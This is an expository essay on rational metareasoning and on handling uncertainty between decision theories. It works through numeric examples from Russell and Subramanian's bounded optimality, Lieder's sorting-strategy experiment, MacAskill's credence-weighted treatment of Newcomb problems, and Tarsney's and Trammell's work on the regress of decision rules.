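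In *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, Horvitz studies how best to divide time between planning a job and doing it. Suppose a job takes 64 minutes with no planning, and 64/(1 + m) minutes after m minutes of planning. Three minutes of planning reduce the total time to 19 minutes, and seven reduce it to 15, but fifteen bring it back up to 19. Seven minutes of planning is best, but working that out is a further task.

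### When to stop thinking

In 1991 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed treating computations like any other purchase. A computation is worth doing if it is likely to improve the agent's choice by more than it costs. This approach is known as *rational metareasoning*. In the simplest case, where the agent acts as soon as the computation is finished,

value of a computation = expected value of the best choice afterwards − expected value of the best choice now − cost

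*Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) states the resulting rule. The agent performs the computation with the highest value, and when none has a positive value, it stops thinking and acts.

Sometimes a computation is useful only because of what it makes possible next, just as looking up a phone number is pointless unless one intends to call. *Learning to select computations* (2017) therefore defines the value of a computation assuming that the agent continues optimally afterwards. Thinking then becomes a sequence of decisions in which the agent chooses either to compute further or to stop and act.

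The example of the patient with two possible illnesses shows when to stop deciding how to decide. Choosing a medicine immediately was worth 6. A test that is right 80% of the time raised this to 8.04, and a perfect test raised it to 9.6. Suppose the 80% test costs 0.5 and the perfect test costs either 1.5 or 2.5, depending on the hospital's fees. The patient thinks these two fees are equally likely. The patient could phone the hospital to find out the fee, but waiting on hold would subtract 0.3.

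| Plan | Expected value after costs |
|---|---|
| Choose a medicine now | 6.00 |
| Take the quick test | 7.54 |
| Take the perfect test | 7.60 |
| Phone, then choose a test | 7.52 |

Testing is clearly worthwhile. Phoning is a second level of deliberation, since it helps the patient choose between tests. If the fee is low, the perfect test is worth 8.1 after costs. If the fee is high, the perfect test is worth only 7.1, and the patient switches to the quick one. With the call, the average is 7.82 before subtracting the call's cost. The call improves the choice by 0.22 but costs 0.3, so the patient should take the perfect test without phoning.

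At a third level, the patient could investigate whether phoning is worthwhile, perhaps by asking a friend how long the hospital keeps people on hold. Even if the friend knew a way to get through that took no time or effort, the patient would gain only 0.22. The patient can't gain more than that from further levels if their only use is to improve the decision about the call, and each level takes more time or effort.

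Working out the 0.22 also takes effort, and for a patient doing the sums on paper, that effort might well outweigh anything the call could gain. Russell and Subramanian (1995) note in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that choosing the best computations is often harder than making the original decision. Lieder and Griffiths (2017) similarly note in *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning* that, for people, fully comparing the advantages and disadvantages of each strategy would usually take longer than simply using the most accurate one.

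In practice, agents need a quick way to estimate the value of thinking. Some chess programs, for example, use simple rules to limit how far ahead they look. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) applies the same idea to AI agents that operate graphical interfaces, where reasoning, using tools, gathering evidence and checking results all cause delay.

### Leaving the choice to a designer

Russell and Subramanian avoid asking the agent to choose its own computations. They ask which program would do best on a given machine, and call an agent that runs it *bounded optimal*. Let M be the machine and E the environments the agent might face, with a probability for each. The designer should

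choose the program l to maximise V(l, M, E)

where l must be a program that M can run, and V is the average value of what happens when it does. The time the program spends thinking is already included, because the world carries on while it runs.

A best program always exists if the machine can hold only finitely many. Russell and Subramanian give the example of a chess computer with eight megabytes of memory, which can hold about 2 to the power of 67 million different programs. At least one of these must have the best expected results under tournament rules, though they don't claim to know which. By contrast, an agent that always makes the perfect move may be impossible to build, because no program could find that move in time.

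They can identify the best program in simpler cases, where each decision is separate and the designer knows how long every procedure takes and how good its answers are on average. In one of their examples, a quick procedure takes 2 seconds and has a quality of 0.2, a medium one takes 5 seconds and has a quality of 0.5, and a slow one takes 7 seconds and has a quality of 0.7. When time runs out, the agent uses its best answer so far, or gets 0 if it has none.

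| Program | Deadline at 10 seconds | Deadline equally likely at any time up to 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Quick only | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Medium only | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Slow only | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Quick, then medium, then slow | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The slow procedure is best when the agent is sure to have 10 seconds. When the deadline could come at any time, the slow procedure finishes before it in only 30% of cases, so the medium one does better. Running all three in order does as well as running the medium one alone, because the early answer from the quick procedure makes up for the delay it causes.

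Russell and Subramanian prove that a single procedure is always best if the deadline is known, or if each second of delay lowers the value of the result by a fixed amount. A selector can be one of the procedures considered. Its running time includes the time it takes to classify, and its average quality reflects its mistakes. The designer can therefore compare it with the other procedures by the same formula, and the agent never has to decide whether classifying is worthwhile.

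The designer still has to decide how long to search for a good program, so the regress remains. But the designer does this work once, and the agent benefits every time it uses the program. In the earlier example of procedures A and B, the selector gained 0.4 per problem. If designing it took effort worth 1,000, the gains would equal that effort after 2,500 problems. An agent that repeated the design process for every problem would use effort worth 1,000 each time to gain 0.4.

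This advantage depends on how well the designer can predict what the agent will face. A program that is best for one mix of problems may do badly if the mix changes, and the agent can't correct this unless the program lets it learn. A person deciding how to live also has no separate designer, but can do something similar by setting aside time to form a habit and then following it without reconsidering it each time.

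### How people choose strategies

Lieder and Griffiths think people avoid the regress by learning to make quick predictions. When someone faces a new problem, they notice a few of its features and use them to estimate how well each strategy would work and how long it would take. They then choose the strategy with the best predicted result after subtracting a penalty for the time. SATzilla chose among SAT solvers in much the same way.

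Each estimate is a weighted sum of features, so making it requires no further deliberation. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that the brain could compute it in a fraction of a second. People improve the weights with experience, and in the model they occasionally try a strategy that doesn't look best, in case they have underestimated it.

*Algorithm selection by rational metareasoning as a model of human strategy selection* (Lieder, Plunkett and colleagues, 2014) tested an early version of this theory by having people sort lists of numbers. Participants could use cocktail sort, which goes back and forth through a list and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order, or merge sort, which combines small sorted groups into larger ones. In pilot studies with 100 people for each method, cocktail sort was faster for lists that were short or nearly in order, and merge sort for long lists nearly in reverse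 order.

Another 100 people took part in the main experiment. They practised both methods on 11 lists, while the computer made sure they followed each step correctly. They then chose a method for each of 18 new lists. To give them a reason to choose carefully, the researchers told them they would have to sort one of the lists by the method they had picked.

| Type of list | Faster method | How often participants chose merge sort |
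|---|---|---|
| Long, nearly reversed | Merge sort | 82% |
| Long, nearly sorted | Cocktail sort | 30% |
| Short, nearly sorted | Cocktail sort | 27% |

83% of participants chose merge sort more often when it was the faster method than when it wasn't. Three older psychological theories had predicted that people would not adapt this way. Two of them assume that people learn only how well each strategy works on average. Cocktail sort had been faster on most of the practice lists, so a person who relied on that average would have kept using it for the long, reversed lists.

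Lieder and colleagues also checked by simulation whether choosing a method saves more time than it takes. They gave their model seven sorting methods and counted the time it spent choosing. The model reached 88% of the highest possible sorting speed, while none of nine versions of the older theories got above 30%.

The experiment is good evidence that people can learn to match strategies to problems after very little practice. But the researchers supplied both strategies and made the important features of the problems easy to see, so participants didn't have to discover them. Participants also chose the slower strategy for more than a quarter of the nearly sorted lists. The results can't show whether anyone thought about how to choose between the strategies, since a quick learned estimate would produce the same pattern.

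Participants still adapted better than the model. Lieder and colleagues suggest that they may have noticed when a list was in reverse order, which the model's measure of order didn't record directly. They may also have imagined using each method on the list before choosing one.

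## Weighing theories instead of picking one, and uncertainty about the weighing rule

A selector uses one procedure for each problem and ignores the others' recommendations. That works if the designer knows which procedure suits each type of problem. But an agent can understand a problem perfectly and still be unsure whether EDT or CDT is right about it. It could then let both theories influence its choice, in proportion to its confidence in each.

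### Nozick's decision value

Robert Nozick, who introduced philosophers to Newcomb's problem, at first leaned towards taking both boxes. By the 1990s, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), he thought the arguments on both sides deserved some weight. He had noticed that even committed two-boxers will take one box if the visible box holds only $1, and that nearly all one-boxers will take both if it holds $900,000.

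Nozick proposed that an agent should choose the act with the highest decision value. If U(a) and V(a) are again the values of act a under CDT and EDT, then

decision value of a = w₁ · U(a) + w₂ · V(a)

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights of the two theories. He also wanted to count what an act symbolises. In a 1991 lecture, published in the Tanner Lectures on Human Values, he argued that breaking a resolution once can stand for breaking it every time, and that the single act then takes on some of the disvalue of all the others.

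The weights in Nozick's formula are "measures of the legitimate force of each principle" (quoted in MacAskill 2014, *Normative Uncertainty*) and do not express doubt. Nozick thought that neither theory was adequate alone, so even an agent with no doubts about rationality would have to combine them. MacAskill objects that Nozick doesn't explain why the weights should have any particular values, or why one should add the two quantities at all.

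### Weighing by credence

MacAskill prefers to treat the disagreement as ordinary uncertainty. An agent can have a credence, or degree of confidence, in a decision theory just as it can in a weather forecast. It multiplies the value each theory gives an act by its credence in that theory and adds up the results:

M(a) = Σ C(D) · V_D(a)

The sum runs over the decision theories the agent takes seriously. C(D) is its credence in theory D, and V_D(a) is the value of act a according to D. The agent chooses the act with the highest M.

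Take Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, but let the visible box hold x dollars. EDT values one box at $990,000 and both at x + $10,000, so it favours one box by 980,000 − x. CDT favours both boxes by x. An agent with credence e in EDT and the rest in CDT takes one box if

e × (980,000 − x) > (1 − e) × x

which simplifies to x < 980,000 × e. The table shows the choices of an agent with a credence of 10% in EDT.

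| Visible box | EDT's advantage for one box × 10% | CDT's advantage for both × 90% | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $97,900 | $900 | One box |
| $50,000 | $93,000 | $45,000 | One box |
| $98,000 | $88,200 | $88,200 | Either |
| $900,000 | $8,000 | $810,000 | Both boxes |

The agent's credences are the same in every row, and only the stakes change. An agent that used EDT alone would take one box in all four rows, and an agent that used CDT alone would take both boxes. With the usual $1,000 in the visible box, a credence in EDT of just over 0.1% is enough for the agent to take one box.

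Weighing can also lead to a combination of choices that neither theory recommends. MacAskill imagines someone who faces two Newcomb problems at once, with a perfect predictor. In the first, the visible box holds a stick of gum and the opaque box may hold the means to save a million children. In the second, the visible box holds the means to save a million children, and the opaque box may hold the means to save another million, plus a stick of gum. EDT recommends taking one box in each problem, and CDT recommends taking both. MacAskill thinks one should take one box in the first problem and both in the second, because any other combination risks a million lives for some gum. A selector that chose a single theory for the whole situation could not recommend this combination.

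However, weighing can do badly on average winnings, the score used earlier to compare procedures. Suppose the visible box holds $200,000 and the predictor responds to the agent's procedure. The agent with a 10% credence in EDT takes both boxes and averages $210,000, while an agent that reliably takes one box averages $990,000. A designer who cares only about average winnings has no reason to weigh the theories here, but weighing suits someone who doubts that average winnings determine which act is rational.

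### Lesions and psychopaths

Critics of EDT often cite the smoking lesion problem, while critics of CDT have the psychopath button, a case the philosopher Andy Egan published in 2007. Paul can press a button that would kill every psychopath. He would prefer a world without psychopaths, and he is almost certain that he isn't one. But he also thinks that only a psychopath would press the button, and he would much rather live among psychopaths than die.

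Most people think Paul should leave the button alone. To see why CDT disagrees, suppose that ridding the world of psychopaths is worth 1 to him and dying is worth −100. He is 0.1% confident that he is a psychopath, but would be 90% confident if he pressed the button. The values of pressing are

U(press) = 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 100 = 0.899

V(press) = 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 100 = −89.9

Doing nothing is worth 0, so CDT recommends pressing and EDT recommends against it. On MacAskill's formula, Paul should not press if his credence in EDT is above about 1%.

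MacAskill uses differences in stakes to explain why people seem to side with CDT about the smoking lesion and with EDT about the button. Based on his own preferences, he estimates that the stakes are about 10 times as high for EDT as for CDT in the smoking lesion, 99 times as high in Newcomb's problem and more than 99 times as high in the button case. Someone with a small credence in EDT could therefore smoke but refuse to press the button.

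He then changes the stakes to see whether intuitions change too. In one version of the lesion case, the lesion makes people burst into flames on their thirty-fifth birthday, and a woman who turns 35 tomorrow has only a faint wish to smoke. MacAskill thinks she clearly shouldn't smoke, although smoking would do her no harm. In a version of the button case, Paul has a few hours to live and the button would kill the infant Hitler. MacAskill now thinks Paul should press it.

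People may find it hard to believe that smoking in the first version is harmless or that a predictor has no hidden influence on the boxes. Both theories would then favour caution without any need to weigh them. MacAskill replies that he would still take one box in the first of the two gum problems if the gum were replaced by the lives of ten thousand children. That is one person's intuition, but *The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021) mentions a study in which people were more likely to take one box when more was at stake for EDT.

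The explanation also depends on how much people imagine is at stake. The payoffs given earlier for the smoking lesion match those of Newcomb's problem, so an agent with a 10% credence in EDT gives up smoking for the same reason it takes one box. It also pays $1,000 when it receives the termite letter, because EDT favours paying by a margin of $999,000 and CDT favours refusing by only $1,000. A selector that sends Newcomb's problem to EDT and the other two to CDT avoids both losses. Weighing protects an agent that can't tell which theory is right, but it also lets a theory influence choices in the problems where that theory does worst.

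### The Evidentialist's Wager

MacAskill and Vallinder's paper argues that an altruist should usually follow EDT even if CDT is much more likely to be right. It begins with a Newcomb problem in which the visible box holds one dose of a life-saving drug and the opaque box holds ten doses or none. With a 99% accurate predictor, EDT values taking only the opaque box at 9.9 lives and taking both at 1.1, a difference of 8.8. CDT favours taking both by one life. An altruist with a 1% credence in EDT would take both boxes, since 0.01 × 8.8 is less than 0.99 × 1.

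But other people may think much as this altruist does and face similar choices. Under EDT, taking one box is evidence that they will also take one box and save more lives. The altruist's choice has no effect on them, so they don't change the values CDT assigns. MacAskill and colleagues calculate that the altruist should take one box only if these people multiply the stakes for EDT by more than 11.25. If the altruist's choice raises the probability that each of them takes one box by one percentage point, about 1,025 such people are enough.

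The paper cites an estimate that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future. If that many people faced the same problem and were correlated with the agent to this slight degree, a credence in EDT of about one in 880 trillion would be enough to decide the choice. Some readers will take this as a reason to follow EDT, and others as a reason to distrust any rule that lets such a tiny credence outweigh a near-certainty.

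The argument requires an altruist, because a selfish agent doesn't care how many lives others save. It also requires that more people tend to choose as the agent does than tend to choose the opposite. MacAskill and colleagues admit that the number of correlated people is a difficult empirical question, but they think it would be a striking coincidence if the two groups cancelled out.

They also give an argument for weighing that doesn't depend on large numbers. Suppose a time machine delivers a book from the year 10,000 that proves which decision theory is correct, and reading it costs $5. If an agent should simply follow the correct theory, whatever its doubts, paying to read the book is a mistake, because the agent will take one box or both regardless and only lose $5. But with lives at stake, it seems reckless not to pay.

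### Whether the theories share a scale

Weighing theories requires numbers that are comparable across them. If a unit of CDT value counted 109 times as much as a unit of EDT value, the agent in the first row of the table would take both boxes. Such comparisons are a serious problem for people who are unsure about morality. Someone torn between saving the most lives and never using a person as a means has no obvious way to decide how many saved lives would balance one violation.

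MacAskill and colleagues think the problem is much easier for EDT and CDT. Both theories take the agent's values as given and differ only in the probabilities they use, so a dollar or a life has the same value in both calculations.

The paper gives an example to show that this choice of scale doesn't guarantee EDT the larger stakes. A donor faces a Newcomb problem with $10,000 for charity in the visible box and either $20,000 or nothing in the opaque one. An evil twin, who always chooses as the donor does, faces the same problem with half the money and gives everything to a cause that undoes the charity's work. With or without the twin, CDT favours taking both boxes by $10,000. EDT would favour taking only the opaque box by $9,600 without the twin, but the twin's choice cancels half of that gain, leaving $4,800.

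Harris (2021), in *Normative Uncertainty and Information Value*, extends the idea to theories that differ in how they handle risk. Such theories can share a scale if they assign the same value to every certain outcome, because under each theory a risky option is worth the same as some certain one. For example, the earlier coin toss for 3 or nothing is worth 1.5 under expected utility theory and 0.75 under the cautious theory with R(p) = p². An agent with equal credence in the two theories values the toss at 1.125, and so prefers it to a certain 1.

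Weighing doesn't work for every procedure in a realistic portfolio. E-admissibility sorts acts into permissible and impermissible without measuring how much better one is than another, and a rule of thumb such as keeping one's promises may do no more than name an act. A selector can use these procedures because it needs only an act from each. To weigh them, a designer would have to invent scores, and the choice of scores might decide the outcome.

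Some ways of responding to uncertainty about theories need no common scale. An agent can follow the theory with the highest credence, a rule known as My Favourite Theory, or choose the act most likely to be permissible, which is known as My Favourite Option. An agent that followed My Favourite Theory with fixed credences would use one theory throughout.

### Doubting the weighing rule

An agent that isn't certain of EDT or CDT is unlikely to be certain of M either. It might see some merit in My Favourite Theory. Even within MacAskill's approach, the weighing rule can be causal or evidential.

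He illustrates this with someone whose credence is 51% in EDT and 49% in CDT. Taking one box is worth 2 million lives under both theories, while taking both boxes is worth 1 million under EDT and 3 million under CDT. Weighted by her credences, taking both is worth 1.98 million, slightly less than taking one. But she regards her own choice as evidence about which theory is right, and if she took both boxes, her credence in CDT would rise to 60%. The evidential version uses the credences she would have after each act, so it values taking both boxes at 2.2 million and recommends doing so. The causal version uses her present credences and recommends taking one box.

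If she is unsure which version to use, she needs a further rule for that uncertainty, which she can also doubt. This regress differs from the earlier one, in which each extra level of thinking took time or effort. In *Metanormative Regress*, Tarsney describes it for an idealised agent that can do any amount of reasoning instantly and without effort. This agent knows every logical truth but not which principles of rational choice are correct. It can work out what each rule recommends at every level, but it doesn't know which recommendation to trust, so it can't justify its choice. Finding a rule that recommends itself wouldn't help, since bad rules can do that too.

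Tarsney calls a principle that determines which acts are permissible a norm. His argument has four premises:

- An act is rational only if some correct norm permits it and that norm applies to the agent.
- If norms apply only to agents who accept them, then an agent that gives some credence to a rival norm forbidding the act needs a higher norm to settle the conflict.
- A reasonable agent is at least slightly unsure about the norms at every level.
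- An idealised agent can sometimes choose rationally.

If the condition in the second premise held, the agent would always need a higher norm and could never choose rationally. Tarsney concludes that at least one norm must apply to agents whether or not they accept it.

MacAskill has two replies to the regress. First, he argues that if it is arbitrary to count doubts about EDT but not doubts about M, it is also arbitrary to count doubts about the weather but not doubts about EDT. The only stopping point that isn't arbitrary in this sense is to ignore all uncertainty and require the act that will in fact turn out best, which would mean giving up decision theory. Second, he says the rules an agent takes seriously often agree at some level. For instance, the causal and evidential versions of M differ only when an act is evidence about which decision theory is true.

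### When the levels converge

Agreement of this kind would stop the regress without requiring the agent to be certain of anything. The economist Philip Trammell proved in 2021 that the levels converge under certain conditions. At each level, the agent must take only finitely many rules seriously, and each rule must give every act a number on one common scale. The rules must also compromise, meaning that when an act's values from the level below differ, each rule gives it a value strictly between the lowest and the highest.

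For example, suppose an agent is valuing a coin toss that pays $280 or nothing. At every level, it has 60% credence in using the expected value and 40% in a cautious rule, which averages the expected value and the worst value. At the first level, the expected value is $140 and the cautious rule gives $70. At the second, the agent applies both rules to its uncertainty about those two figures. The expected value is now 0.6 × $140 + 0.4 × $70 = $112, and the cautious rule gives the average of $112 and $70, which is $91.

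| Level | Expected-value rule | Cautious rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $140.00 | $70.00 |
| 2 | $112.00 | $91.00 |
| 3 | $103.60 | $97.30 |
| 4 | $101.08 | $99.19 |

The two values approach $100. If the alternative is a certain $95, the rules disagree at the first two levels, but from the third level on they both favour the coin toss. If the alternative is a certain $100, they disagree at every numbered level. The agent can still work out that the two options are equally good, because three times the first value plus four times the second is $700 at every level, so their common limit must be $100.

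Tarsney considers Trammell's argument the most promising way to show that the levels converge, but he thinks its conditions are too strict. My Favourite Theory fails them because it adopts one theory's value instead of compromising, and My Favourite Option doesn't seem to put acts on a scale of value. Tarsney also thinks an idealised agent should give some credence to infinitely many rules. Even when Trammell's conditions hold, the process may have to continue past all the numbered levels, as in Lipman's hierarchy, unless the rules meet further requirements.

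A rule that allows no trade-offs can determine the result even when the agent has little credence in it. Suppose the agent has a 99% credence in the expected-value rule and a 1% credence in maximin, which values the coin toss at its worst outcome, zero. At the next level, maximin again gives zero and the expected value falls by 1%, from $140 to $138.60. It falls by another 1% at each further level, approaching zero, so the agent ends up preferring any certain sum, even one cent, to the coin toss.

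MacAskill gives a case in which the levels never settle. An agent has a credence of 18/23 in a neutral rule and 5/23 in a cautious rule, which takes square roots so that large gains count for less. Act A is worth 1 if the neutral rule is right and 0 otherwise, while act B is worth 4 if the cautious rule is right and 0 otherwise. Under the neutral rule, A scores 18/23 and B scores 20/23. Under the cautious rule, they score 18/23 and 10/23, because the square root of 4 is 2. The neutral rule favours B by 2/23, while the cautious rule favours A by 8/23, four times as much. After rescaling, the agent faces the same problem at the next level with A and B swapped, and the swap repeats forever. Trammell's theorem doesn't cover this case, because MacAskill resets the scale at each level. MacAskill accepts that in such a case there may be no fact about which act is most rational.

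When the levels do converge, a designer can work through them once and build the result into a selector as a fixed rule. The agent then never has to examine the rule, because doing so wouldn't change its choices. But the designer has to score every procedure numerically and leave out rules like maximin, and both steps rely on judgements that someone could doubt.

### Acting while the doubt remains

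The philosopher Andrew Sepielli distinguishes conscious doubt from the mild doubt that people have about anything they wouldn't bet their lives on. For example, he can play a chord on the guitar without thinking, although he isn't absolutely certain what the strings are, but on the banjo he has to stop and work it out. In his view, people can be guided by a rule they don't consciously doubt, even if they would admit on reflection that it might be wrong.

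This is a plausible account of how people manage to act. But Sepielli concedes it doesn't show when acting on an uncertain rule is reckless. He suggests it is better to take a leap of faith about a rule for handling moral doubt than about an ordinary moral rule, and better still to take it about a rule for handling doubt about those rules. Tarsney finds this plausible for people, who may never fully meet the demands of rationality, but not for an idealised agent.

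A selector that never examines its top rule has no conscious doubt about it, even if the rule is terrible. Sepielli's distinction therefore explains how the selector can act but gives no reason to trust it. If he is right about the levels, a designer who compared several ways of weighing theories before fixing one has at least taken a smaller risk than one who simply assumed CDT.

Harris thinks the regress misdescribes the choice people face. Someone wondering whether to pick up a five-cent coin from the gutter must, at each moment, either decide or keep deliberating, and both are choices. Since they have to choose anyway, Harris holds that they should do their best with the judgement they have at that moment, and they don't need infinitely many decision rules to do so.

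Harris's view suits an agent with limited time, and it lets a selector act on a top rule that nobody has fully justified, so long as the rule reflects the best judgement available. But if a selector can't examine its top rule, its designer has decided in advance that it won't deliberate further about that rule, perhaps with less information than the agent has now. The view is also harder to apply to Tarsney's idealised agent, which can finish any deliberation instantly and still not know which rule is correct. And someone could question the norm "do your best" too, unless it applies to people whether or not they accept it.

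### A norm that applies regardless of belief

Tarsney himself holds that exactly one norm of practical rationality has this status. He identifies it as the *enkratic principle*, which requires people to act in line with their beliefs about what they have reason to do. As he formulates it, people should maximise expected choiceworthiness, where an act's choiceworthiness is the strength of the objective reasons for it. They should give weight to their doubts about those reasons, such as doubts about which moral theory is true. But they should follow the principle even if they doubt it, so the regress stops at the second level.

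Some philosophers stop the regress one level earlier. Brian Weatherson, for example, holds that people should follow the correct first-level norms whatever they believe about them. Applied to decision theories, this would mean that if CDT is correct, an agent with good reasons to doubt it should still use it rather than weigh it against EDT. Tarsney thinks stopping at the second level is better motivated, because he takes practical rationality to consist in responding well to one's beliefs about one's reasons.

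If either of them is right, a selector isn't defective just because its top rule is fixed. Every rational agent depends at some point on a norm whose authority doesn't come from the agent's approval. But the rule must be the correct one, and leaving it unexamined doesn't make it correct. A selector that sorts problems by type would satisfy Tarsney's principle only if its choices maximised expected choiceworthiness.

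Tarsney's principle also leaves the dispute between EDT and CDT unresolved. It gives weight only to doubts about objective reasons, and he puts theories of how to respond to uncertainty, such as EDT and CDT, in a separate category. Calculating expected choiceworthiness requires either EDT's probabilities or CDT's, so a designer who adopted the principle as a top rule would still have to choose between them.
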